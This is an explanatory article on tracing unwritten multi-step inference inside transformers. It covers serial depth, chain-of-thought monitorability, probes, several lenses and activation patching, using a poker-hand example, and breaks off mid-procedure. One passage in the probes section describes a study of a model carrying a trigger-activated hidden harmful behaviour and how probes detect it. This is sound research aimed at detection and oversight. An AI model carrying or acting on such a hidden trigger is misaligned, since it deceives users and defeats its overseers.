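# Tracing multi-step inference through the layers of a transformer

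## Several inference steps inside one forward pass

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. For each new token, the network runs once, taking in the tokens so far and producing a score for every possible next token. This run is called a forward pass. Almost all large language models are transformers, in which every forward pass goes through a fixed stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers.

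Some questions can be answered only by using a fact that they do not mention. A model can complete "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8" straight away, although "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. "Spider" is an intermediate conclusion. If the model writes no reasoning down, this conclusion can exist only in its activations, the vectors of numbers that it computes during the forward pass. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how such internal computations produce a model's behaviour. It includes finding unwritten conclusions, following them from layer to layer and establishing whether the answer depends on them.

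### Two poker hands

In a hypothetical example of such a chain, two players hold five cards each, and the model has to name the winner with a single token, "A" or "B". Player A has a full house (three cards of one rank and two of another) and player B has a flush (five cards of one suit). A full house beats a flush, so A wins. If A's 4♠ were a 9♠ instead, A would have only three of a kind, which loses to a flush.

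| | A's hand | A's hand after the change | B's hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | K♠ K♥ K♦ 4♣ 4♠ | K♠ K♥ K♦ 4♣ 9♠ | A♥ J♥ 8♥ 5♥ 2♥ |
| Ranks | three kings, two fours | three kings, a four, a nine | five different ranks |
| Suits | two spades, one of each other suit | two spades, one of each other suit | five hearts |
| Category | full house | three of a kind | flush |
| Winner | A | B | |

The prompt contains only the top row, and the answer only the bottom one. Between them lies a chain in which each item depends on what stands to its left:

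```
A's cards → counts of ranks and suits → A's category ─┐


├→ winner
B's cards → counts of ranks and suits → B's category ─┘
```

Changing one card leaves A's suit counts as they were but alters the rank counts, and through them the category and the winner. (The category does not always suffice. Between two full houses the rank of the triple decides. With these hands it does.)

### One token through the layers

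For simplicity, we treat the 4♠ in A's hand as one token. The model first replaces the token with its embedding, a vector from a learned table. The classic design then adds a second vector for the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Every other token in the prompt has its own residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way the layers communicate.

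Each layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Write $h_{\ell-1}$ for the residual streams at all positions as they enter layer $\ell$. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update for one layer as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

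Both parts add to the stream. After $L$ layers the stream is therefore the embedding plus everything that any layer has contributed:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

As a result, Elhage and colleagues point out, information stays in the residual stream until a later layer cancels it. For example, a count that layer 10 adds is still there for layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it.

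Attention moves information between positions. The module consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position $t$ a head computes a query vector $q_t$, a key vector $k_t$ and a value vector $W_V h_t$. It compares the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to 1, and adds a weighted mix of the values to the stream:

$$\text{output at } t = W_O \sum_{t' \le t} A_{t,t'}\, W_V h_{t'}, \qquad A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

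Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The weights $A$ determine where the information comes from, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and in what form it arrives. A head at the 4♠ might attend to an earlier card of the same rank, the 4♣, and add a signal for "pair" to the stream at the 4♠. A head cannot attend to later positions, so if A's hand comes first in the prompt, the streams at A's cards contain nothing about B's.

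The MLP works on each position separately. To compute $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, it expands the stream into a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each number (the original transformer sets negative numbers to zero), and shrinks the result back to the stream's length. Barez and colleagues describe MLPs as the place where models often transform features and retrieve facts. An MLP could apply a rule such as "three of one rank and two of another make a full house" once attention has brought the needed information to one position.

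After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the last position of the prompt by a fixed matrix, the unembedding. This gives the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which a softmax turns into probabilities. For the poker prompt, the model favours A if the logit for "A" is higher than the logit for "B". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study that draws on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes the stream as encoding little more at the start than which token is at that position, and as becoming, by the last layer, a vector that the unembedding can turn directly into a prediction. Removing all the layers shows how much they contribute. Elhage and colleagues show that a model with only the embedding and unembedding can do no better than predict each token from the one before it, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

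### Why dependent steps need successive layers

In the layer equation, every attention head in layer $\ell$, at every position, reads from the same $h_{\ell-1}$, so no head can use another head's output from that layer. The layer's MLP can use the heads' outputs because its input is $h'_\ell$. A single layer can therefore fetch information and then transform it, but any step that depends on the result must happen in a later layer.

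Extra token positions do not remove this limit. At the last token, attention in layer 15 reads the earlier tokens only as they stood after layer 14. Layer 15 therefore cannot use, at any position, a result that first appears over A's cards in layer 20. A longer prompt allows more parallel work but does not add layers to any path. In the poker case, the model can count ranks and suits for both hands in parallel, then classify both hands in parallel, but it cannot classify a hand before its counts exist. If "full house" appears in the residual stream only after the last layer, it is too late to help decide who wins.

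*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) states that without written steps, a transformer's depth limits the number of serial computations it can perform. In complexity theory, the relevant class is TC⁰, the problems solvable by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates whose depth stays fixed as the input grows and whose number of gates grows only polynomially. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that write no intermediate steps inside TC⁰. Claims that a particular problem lies outside TC⁰ mostly rest on unproven conjectures, although *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues (2024) with the first lower bounds for multi-layer models that need no such assumption. Most of this theory concerns inputs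 that grow without limit while the network stays the same. A problem about two five-card hands has a small, fixed size, so these results don't rule out that a given model solves it in one pass.

A chain of ten steps does not always need ten layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length can decide whether a path leads from one point of a directed graph to another, even if the path has many links. The familiar method for such problems is doubling, which joins neighbouring links into stretches of two, then those into stretches of four, and so on. All the joins in a round happen at once, so eight links take three rounds. A researcher who looks for one step per layer, in the order a person would take them, may therefore be looking for the wrong pattern.

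How much serial work fits into one forward pass depends partly on what counts as a step. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure the longest chain of elementary operations, such as one addition or one multiplication, that a model can go through between one readable token and the next. Their upper bounds for Google's open Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 for the smallest they examine to 11,662 for the largest. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count more work as a single operation and get an upper bound of 73 for a typical layer of the smallest model. Most of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers, which takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds for $n$ numbers. These figures are upper limits on the number of inferences and give little indication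 of how many a trained model actually makes.

### What writing changes

Once a forward pass has produced its logits, the model picks a token and appends it to the text, and the next forward pass takes that token in at the first layer. Models use this loop when they write out their reasoning before answering, which is called a chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) observe in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in a transformer the written text is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones, so it serves as a working memory. If the model first writes "A has a full house, B has a flush", it can use all of its layers to work out each category. Both categories are then part of the input, so the forward pass that names the winner only has to compare them.

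Li and colleagues prove that with $T$ written steps a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can solve. They also trained small transformers on four tasks, with and without written steps. Addition with a modulus is easy to do in parallel, and shallow models can learn it without written steps. The other three tasks were composing permutations, squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating a logic circuit, all of which theorists believe to be inherently serial. Models with written steps succeeded at these once their depth passed a small threshold, while those without needed great depth or failed. Li and colleagues and *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* both show, under somewhat different assumptions, that if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model remains in the same weak class as a model without written steps.

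A model can use written and unwritten reasoning together. Korbak and colleagues stress that a chain of thought is an incomplete record of the model's reasoning. The model runs a full forward pass to produce each token, and it can make inferences within that pass that it never writes down.

Some designs loosen the constraint without making the model write out intermediate steps. A looped transformer runs its layers several times before it produces a token, and Meta's experimental COCONUT feeds the final hidden vector back into the first layer in place of a word. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that a thousand such steps would make the unwritten chain a thousand times longer. They find that this chain has grown slowly in openly released models in recent years. There is little public evidence about closed models. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the computation graphs of the company's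 frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, have a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, while some reporting suggests that Astra may be looped.

### Three accounts of a correct answer

Suppose a model names A for the original hands and B when the hands include the 9♠. It may have computed the hand's category and used it to answer. If so, the activations at some layer represent "full house", and later layers take that representation as input and compare it with "flush" to reach the verdict. The network would then be carrying out the chain in the diagram internally.

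Alternatively, the model may have computed the category without using it to reach the verdict. Language models learn to predict all kinds of text, and a passage about these cards could continue with the words "a full house". Representing the category would help predict those words, even if the model never writes them. The model could compute the verdict another way, for instance directly from the counts.

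On the remaining account, the model doesn't use the category and reaches the answer by a learned association between cards and winners. It can hardly have memorised every case, since there are about four trillion ways to deal two five-card hands, but coarse associations can get many cases right. The rule "three kings usually win" gives the right answer only for the original hands, and "five hearts usually win" only for the changed ones. A model that gets both versions right is not relying on either rule alone, but it might still have many narrower rules, with kings and a pair over hearts learned separately from queens and a pair over clubs. It has a real category only if one internal representation stands for full houses in general and the comparison uses it.

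We cannot decide between these accounts from accuracy alone, because all of them can produce the same answers. Barez and colleagues distinguish between information that an observer can decode from activations and information that the model's behaviour depends on. Lenses and probes, which translate activations into words or properties, provide evidence about what can be decoded. To test what the behaviour depends on, a researcher has to change the activations, for example by patching in some from another forward pass. In the poker example, a researcher could replace "full house" with "three of a kind" inside the model while the prompt still shows the two fours. The answer should switch to B if the model uses the category, and stay at A if the model computes the category but ignores it. If the model works by association, there is no category to replace, although a probe might still output one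 because the probe itself has learned to combine the rank counts.

Barez and colleagues caution that a computation researchers have identified may be only one of several that jointly produce a behaviour. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a comparison of categories and a crude preference for kings can both contribute to the logit for "A" in the same forward pass.

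## Reading intermediate conclusions from each layer

To look for "full house" inside the model, a researcher records the residual stream at one token position after one layer and translates that vector into something readable. Repeating this at every layer shows how deep in the network the category first becomes readable and what replaces it later. Researchers can translate the vector with a probe trained on labelled examples or with a lens, which reuses the model's own output step. They can also use Patchscopes, which inserts the vector into a run on a new prompt, where the model's later layers process it. Any of these methods can show a conclusion the model never computed or miss one that it did.

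### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. To build one for full houses, the researcher runs the model on thousands of prompts with different hands, saves the vector $h_\ell$ at each hand's last card, and labels it with the hand's category. A linear probe fits a matrix and an offset to these examples:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_{\text{probe}}\, h_\ell + b_{\text{probe}})$$

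A nonlinear probe puts one or more hidden layers between the activation and the prediction. In both cases the researcher trains a separate probe for each layer and scores it on hands that were not in the training set. The examples need to be balanced. Only about one in 700 random five-card hands is a full house, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right more than 99.8% of the time.

High accuracy means that the category can be computed from the activations, but the probe may be computing it instead of the model. Suppose layer 10 contains only the number of cards of each rank, and the model never uses these counts to compute the category. The sum of the squared counts is $3^2 + 2^2 = 13$ for a full house, 17 for four of a kind, 11 for three of a kind, 9 for two pairs, 7 for one pair and 5 for five different ranks. Since only a full house gives 13, a nonlinear probe that learns this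 sum can identify full houses almost perfectly from the counts alone.

A linear probe cannot do the same. Take two full houses, KKK44 and 444KK, and two hands with four of a kind, KKKK4 and 4444K. Each pair of hands contains five kings and five fours in total, so any linear score has the same average over both pairs. No threshold can therefore separate the full houses from the fours of a kind. This is a reason to prefer linear probes, although they can compute some properties too. For example, a linear probe can detect that B has a heart flush from activations that contain only the number of hearts, by applying a threshold to that number.

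Several controls help to separate what the activations contain from what the probe adds. Barez and colleagues describe a control task that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, in which the researcher gives the inputs random labels and trains the same probe on them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}$$

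A probe that does nearly as well on random labels as on the real ones has enough capacity to memorise hands, so its success on the real labels means little. But this test does not detect the probe that squares the counts. Random labels have no relation to the counts, so that probe would fail the control task and appear highly selective.

Another check is to compare the model with an untrained copy, which has the same architecture but random weights. The copy's activations still carry a scrambled version of the cards. If a probe finds full houses there just as well, the result at layer 10 is not evidence of anything the model learned. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that, with a complex enough mapping, even a randomly initialised network can appear to implement a chosen algorithm.

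The most informative control for the poker case is a baseline trained on the input alone. This baseline is the same type of probe, but its input is a list of 52 zeros and ones that records which cards are in the hand. The argument about kings and fours also applies to this list if the suits are chosen suitably, so a linear probe on the raw cards must make mistakes. If a linear probe at layer 20 makes none on a varied set of hands, the layers before it have combined the cards nonlinearly. But those layers may have computed something like the sum of squares rather than the category itself.

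In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed measuring how easily a probe extracts a property, not only whether it can. Their score, based on minimum description length, rewards accuracy and penalises the complexity needed to reach it. A low score or low accuracy does not prove that a property is absent, since the probe may be too weak to find it.

The direction a probe finds also may not be the one that the model's later layers use. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They averaged the model's activations after the answer "yes" to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and subtracted the average after "no". The resulting direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. They suggest that the two groups of activations lie so far apart that many directions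 would separate them. The probe can therefore detect triggered inputs, but its high score doesn't show how the model produces the harmful behaviour.

### The logit lens

Training a probe requires the researcher to decide beforehand which conclusion to look for. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, needs no labels and no training. It takes the residual stream after an intermediate layer, applies the model's final rescaling step and unembedding, and ranks the whole vocabulary by the resulting scores:

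$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

This is the prediction the model would make if the layers after $\ell$ added nothing to the stream. It is a reasonable approximation near the end of the network, where the remaining layers add little.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, applies the logit lens to Gemma-3-4b, an open Google model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". From layer 15, the lowest shown, the top tokens are at first possible next words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29.

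Errors typically come from reading an early activation in the last layer's format. If layer 10 represents "spider" in a different direction from the one the unembedding uses, the lens returns word fragments or unrelated tokens even though the concept is there. The affected layers vary by model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) reports that the logit lens was unreliable on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models. On an example text, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo.

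The lens can also miss an intermediate conclusion that is in the right format. The lens ranks candidates for the next token, and "spider" is a poor continuation of "the animal that spins webs has", so grammatical but uninformative words can rank above "spider".

### Patchscopes

The logit lens discards the layers after $\ell$. Ghandeharioun and colleagues keep them in *Patchscopes* (2024), but have them work on a different prompt. The method uses two forward passes:

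1. Model $M$ processes a source prompt $S$, and the researcher saves the activation at position $i$ after layer $\ell$.
2. Model $M^*$, which can be the same model, processes a target prompt $T$. The researcher overwrites its activation at position $i^*$ and layer $\ell^*$ with the saved vector and lets the model continue.

The target prompt is meant to make the model put the vector into words. Barez and colleagues give the example "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", with the saved vector inserted at the question mark. The pattern encourages the model to repeat whatever that position represents. For the poker hand, a researcher could insert the vector from the 4♠ and see whether the model writes "full house". Unlike the logit lens, the method can return phrases of any length.

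The logit lens is the special case in which the researcher inserts the vector after the last layer of the same model, so only the rescaling and the unembedding remain and the target prompt has no influence. Inserting the vector at an earlier layer gives the model more layers in which to translate it.

It also lets the model do further computation on the vector. If the vector contains only "three kings, two fours", the remaining layers might work out "full house" during the second pass, just as a nonlinear probe might. Barez and colleagues report a similar problem with methods such as LatentQA, which train a separate model to answer questions about activations. These models can reconstruct the original prompt and infer the answer from it, and in recent tests this failure was severe and common. The model also never encountered an inserted vector during training, so its output may distort what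 the vector contains or omit part of it.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens to correct the mismatch in format while keeping the logit lens's single step. For each layer, they train a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ that convert the activation before the model's output step reads it:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

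The training minimises the average divergence between the model's real output distribution and the lens's prediction,

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_\ell)\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The model's own weights stay fixed. Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens predicted text substantially better than the logit lens and gave sensible output on GPT-Neo at depths where the logit lens failed. They also found that the features with the most influence on its predictions were influential in the model itself.

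A lens that predicts a model's output well can miss the steps that lead to it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic compare lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One question has the answer "red" and the intermediate conclusion "Mars". The logit lens ranks "Mars" and then "red" first in the upper layers, but returns fragments such as "vah" below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens ranks "red" first from 38% onward, and "Mars" appears at some layers, but below the predicted answer. On a line of poetry and a picture made of text characters, the tuned lens's top reading is whitespace, because whitespace comes next.

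Gurnee and colleagues also found that, in the first third of the network, the tuned lens predicts better than the logit lens because of its offset, which is the same for every prompt. The trained matrix at these depths is almost the identity, and removing the offset makes the readings nearly the same as the logit lens's.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues replace the trained matrix with one that measures the effect of an activation on the rest of the network. If a researcher changes the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a small amount $\delta$, the final residual stream at that position and every later position $t'$ changes by approximately

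$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\, \delta$$

The matrix of derivatives on the right is a Jacobian. It depends on the prompt, so the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses its average over many prompts, positions $t$ and positions $t' \ge t$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\; t,\; t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

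The readout then treats $J_\ell$ as a substitute for all the remaining layers:

$$\mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Setting $J_\ell = I$, the identity matrix, turns this into the formula for the logit lens. The derivative shows why that is a fair approximation in late layers. If $c_{k,t}$ is what layer $k$ adds to the residual stream at position $t$, then

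$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = I + \sum_{k > \ell} \frac{\partial c_{k,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

The logit lens keeps only the $I$ and drops the sum. Close to the output the sum has few terms, so dropping it loses little. The J-lens includes the sum and also effects on later positions, which an activation can reach only through attention. A concept can therefore rank highly because it tends to influence what the model writes several words later, even if it would make no sense as the next word.

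Averaging separates a general tendency from the effects of one prompt. In a particular sentence, "spider" might raise the score of "eight" because the sentence asks about legs. The average over a thousand unrelated texts mostly reflects the tendency of "spider" to make the model mention spiders.

The standard lens for Sonnet 4.5 uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens and takes the derivatives at the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes added noise. Each sequence requires one backward pass for every dimension of the residual stream, though these passes can run in batches. A lens based on only ten sequences did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens.

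For each token $w$ in the vocabulary, the method also gives a direction in the residual stream. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes this J-lens vector as

$$v_w = J_\ell^{\top} u_w$$

where $u_w$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix after absorbing the linear part of the final rescaling. Among all small changes of equal size, a change along $v_w$ raises the token's score the most on average, to first order. The inner product of $v_w$ with an activation measures how strongly the activation favours the token, so a J-lens vector works like a linear probe that needs no labels. Researchers can also use these vectors to swap one concept for another.

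On the Gemma prompt about the animal that spins webs, *J-Space* finds that "spiders" enters the J-lens readout at layer 21. The concept ranks first from layer 22 to 24, before the logit lens shows it. At layer 25, the readout shifts to "legs" and "claws".

Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses more systematically on six sets of prompts with known intermediate conclusions, each a single token. They counted a conclusion as recovered if it was among the top $k$ tokens at any layer, and combined the results for different values of $k$ into one score. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and larger on translation, order of operations, rhyme and misspelled words. The tuned lens scored lowest and recovered almost nothing on the evocative passages and the rhymes, where the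 next token was a full stop or a line break.

The ranking of the lenses depends on the goal. The tuned lens predicts the model's next token best at every depth, and the J-lens does worse than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues chose both the prompts and the measure of success for their comparison, and counting a hit at any layer gives each lens many chances to succeed. They also found that ablating the J-lens vectors changed the output on multi-step questions about twice as much as ablating the other lenses' directions.

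### Why regression skips ahead

The tuned lens and the J-lens both replace the later layers with one matrix, but their readings differ. An outside reviewer, whom Anthropic asked to comment on the work, attributes the difference to what each method estimates. The tuned lens uses regression to find the best guess about the end of the network given that "spider" is present now, and this guess includes everything that later layers usually derive from "spider". The J-lens uses the Jacobian, which gives the effect of a tiny increase in "spider". This increase is too small to switch on later computations that are currently off, so the reading omits much of what they would derive.

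Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that the strength $s$ of "spider" at layer $\ell$ is 1 in one context out of a hundred and 0 in the others. The residual stream carries "spider" forward unchanged, and a later neuron adds $\max(0, s - 0.5)$ to the direction for "eight".

| | "Spider" at the end, per unit of $s$ | "Eight" at the end, per unit of $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1 | 0.5 |
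| Average derivative | 1 | 0.01 |

Regression compares the contexts with and without a spider, and the neuron's output rises from 0 to 0.5 between them. The derivative is 1 in the one context where the neuron is active and 0 in the other 99, so it averages 0.01. "Spider" therefore outweighs "eight" by a hundred to one with the derivative, but by only two to one with regression. The tuned lens gives even more weight to "eight" than this regression does, because it is trained to match the next-token distribution. If the next token is "eight", reporting "spider" does not lower its loss.

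The same reviewer thinks the J-lens's advantage also comes from its use of later positions. In Anthropic's comparison of variants, versions restricted to the current position recovered intermediates only slightly better than the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues describe their qualitative results as robust to such choices, so both explanations may be partly right.

### From J-lens vectors to the J-space

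The vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. If any combination of J-lens vectors were allowed, it could typically reproduce any activation, and finding "spider" in the combination would mean little. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights:

$$\mathcal{J}_k = \left\{ \sum_{w} a_w v_w \;:\; a_w \ge 0,\ \text{at most } k \text{ of the } a_w \text{ are nonzero} \right\}$$

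*J-Space* usually sets $k$ to 25 or less. This limit comes from a test that added J-lens vectors to the reconstruction of an activation until the next vector improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would have. In the middle layers, the typical count levelled off at about 25.

The J-space is a union of cones, one for each choice of $k$ tokens. It is not a vector space, because the sum of two of its members may need more than $k$ J-lens vectors. Every activation splits into a J-space component, which is the nearest point in this set, and a remainder. The component accounts for at most 10% of the variance of the activations, so a reader who looks only at the active J-lens vectors misses most of what the residual stream contains.

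### What the J-lens misses

Because each J-lens vector belongs to one token, the lens has no entry for "full house". At best, "full" and "house" would both rank highly, and the reader would have to put them together. In Anthropic's examples, "blackmail" appeared as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot".

Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens for longer words. They had Claude write short passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 words without using it, and averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages. If $\mu_w$ is the average for word $w$, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations, the template is

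$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

with a small constant $\lambda$ for stability. On 126 multi-step questions, the J-lens did much worse as the intermediate conclusion grew from one token to four, while the template lens stayed about level. A result called Stein's lemma connects the two methods. If the activations followed a normal distribution and alone determined the output, the template would approximate an averaged derivative. Neither condition holds exactly in a real model, and the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer in early layers. This fits the reviewer's account, since templates, like regression, come from correlations.

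The oracle lens, an extension that uses more compute, trains one model to propose phrases for an activation and another to turn the phrases back into directions. On a prompt containing faulty code, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which described the bug. After rescaling, it explained 31% of the variance in activations from Claude Haiku 4.5.

Even a complete list of concepts doesn't show how they are related. A readout with "flush", "pair" and "winner" would not show which player has the flush. The poker comparison depends on who holds which hand, so a lens reading would have to be combined with evidence about positions or with an intervention. Some readouts also make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often.

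A sensible-looking readout may still add little to what is visible in the text. One independent test used a J-lens for the open model Qwen2.5-7B to detect whether the model had silently followed a hint. The test compared the lens with a baseline that used only word frequencies, which serves the same purpose as the input-only control for probes. On new examples, the lens scored 0.746 and the baseline scored 0.690, a smaller gap than the tester had required in advance.

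### A failed replication on GPT-2

A self-described beginner, who wrote the code with AI help, tried to reproduce the J-lens's advantage on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The tester first checked that setting $J_\ell = I$ gave exactly the logit lens and that the computed derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the real network. The first J-lens used 30 sequences, and a later one used 150. The tester then recorded how highly each lens ranked the model's top choice for the next token on 60 new prompts.

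The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. In the small model's early layers, the J-lens typically ranked the correct token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1st and 43rd. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the J-lens's average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, still far behind the logit lens. The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead.

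The main test is weak evidence about intermediate conclusions, because Anthropic's results already show that the J-lens is the worst predictor of the next token. The result for later tokens counts more against the J-lens, since its definition includes influence on later text, but the tester never looked for a known intermediate conclusion such as "spider". The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and models that small may have few intermediate steps that they don't write out. A replication on the larger, 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 reproduced findings from the original study with a lens based on 25 prompts.

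The GPT-2 experiment also exposed a problem with using rankings as a measure. When the tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$, the J-lens now won at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top choice was always one of the same nine generic filler tokens. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can score well even if its output doesn't depend on the prompt.

### The R-lens and the early layers

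In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether they do contain such content and the lens fails to read it. The R-lens, a modification by other researchers, gives some support to the idea that the lens is failing. It is based on the idea that errors build up as derivatives pass backward through many layers, so the distortion is worst in the layers farthest from the output.

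The R-lens leaves the forward pass alone and changes three rules in the backward pass, which come from an older method called layer-wise relevance propagation:

- The rescaling step divides the stream by a measure of its size. The R-lens treats this divisor as a constant.
- Many MLPs use the function $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth switch between 0 and 1. Its derivative is $\sigma(z) + z\,\sigma'(z)$, and the R-lens keeps only $\sigma(z)$.
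- Where an MLP multiplies two branches, ordinary derivatives credit each branch with the full product. The R-lens gives each branch half.

The developers compared the two lenses on five kinds of prompts, including factual questions, translation and rhymes. They measured how often the known intermediate appeared among the top ten tokens, averaged over the layers, which is a stricter measure than counting a hit at any layer. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest model of either architecture they tested, but it did better on all the others. The gain grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

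In individual examples, the R-lens showed "Japan" on "sushi" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the J-lens. On "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", it showed "basketball" at layer 4 instead of layer 20. On "Verona", it ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The developers trained linear probes to estimate how early such readings could be possible, and the R-lens came closer to that estimate than the J-lens did. For landmarks, the R-lens readings appeared even earlier than the probes' estimate, which suggests the estimate is rough.

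These modified rules no longer give the true derivative of the network, so an R-lens vector is not guaranteed to be the direction with the greatest average effect on the output. The developers therefore removed the intermediate conclusion's direction from the activations on 30 factual questions, sampling eight answers to each. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. The exceptions were two smaller models when the direction was removed from only the first half of the layers.

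## Testing a trace by changing activations

Even if a lens shows "full house" at layer 20, the model may name the winner without using it. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher changes the activation during a forward pass, runs the remaining layers on the result, and compares the output with that of the normal run. This change is called an intervention. The researcher can remove the activation, replace it with one from another prompt, or swap one concept in it for another.

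For the poker prompt, a convenient measure of the output is the logit difference, which is the logit for "A" minus the logit for "B". It is positive when the model names A, and it also shows effects too small to change the model's answer.

### Ablation

Ablation removes part of the computation to see what depends on it. The part can be a whole attention head or MLP, or a single direction in the residual stream. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 that stands for "full house", removing that direction gives

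$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

If this lowers the logit difference for the original hands from +3.0 to −0.5, the answer appears to depend on something the model stores along $v$. As a control, the researcher subtracts a random vector of the same size, which should have much less effect.

Replacing a component's output with zeros can do damage unrelated to the information the component carries. If a head adds almost the same large vector on every prompt, later layers have learned to work with that vector and may fail without it. Researchers often use the component's average output instead. But an average can also be unrealistic. For example, the average of the poker hands KKK44 and KKK49 contains one and a half fours. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) test two other replacements: a fixed vector optimised to do as little harm as possible,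 and the component's output on a related prompt.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one forward pass into another. In the standard design, the two prompts differ in one detail and have different answers. Here the clean prompt gives A the full house K♠ K♥ K♦ 4♣ 4♠, and the corrupted prompt has the 9♠ in place of the 4♠. B holds the heart flush in both. With invented numbers, the test goes as follows:

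1. The model processes the clean prompt, and the researcher saves its activations. The logit difference is +3.0.
2. The model processes the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is −2.0.
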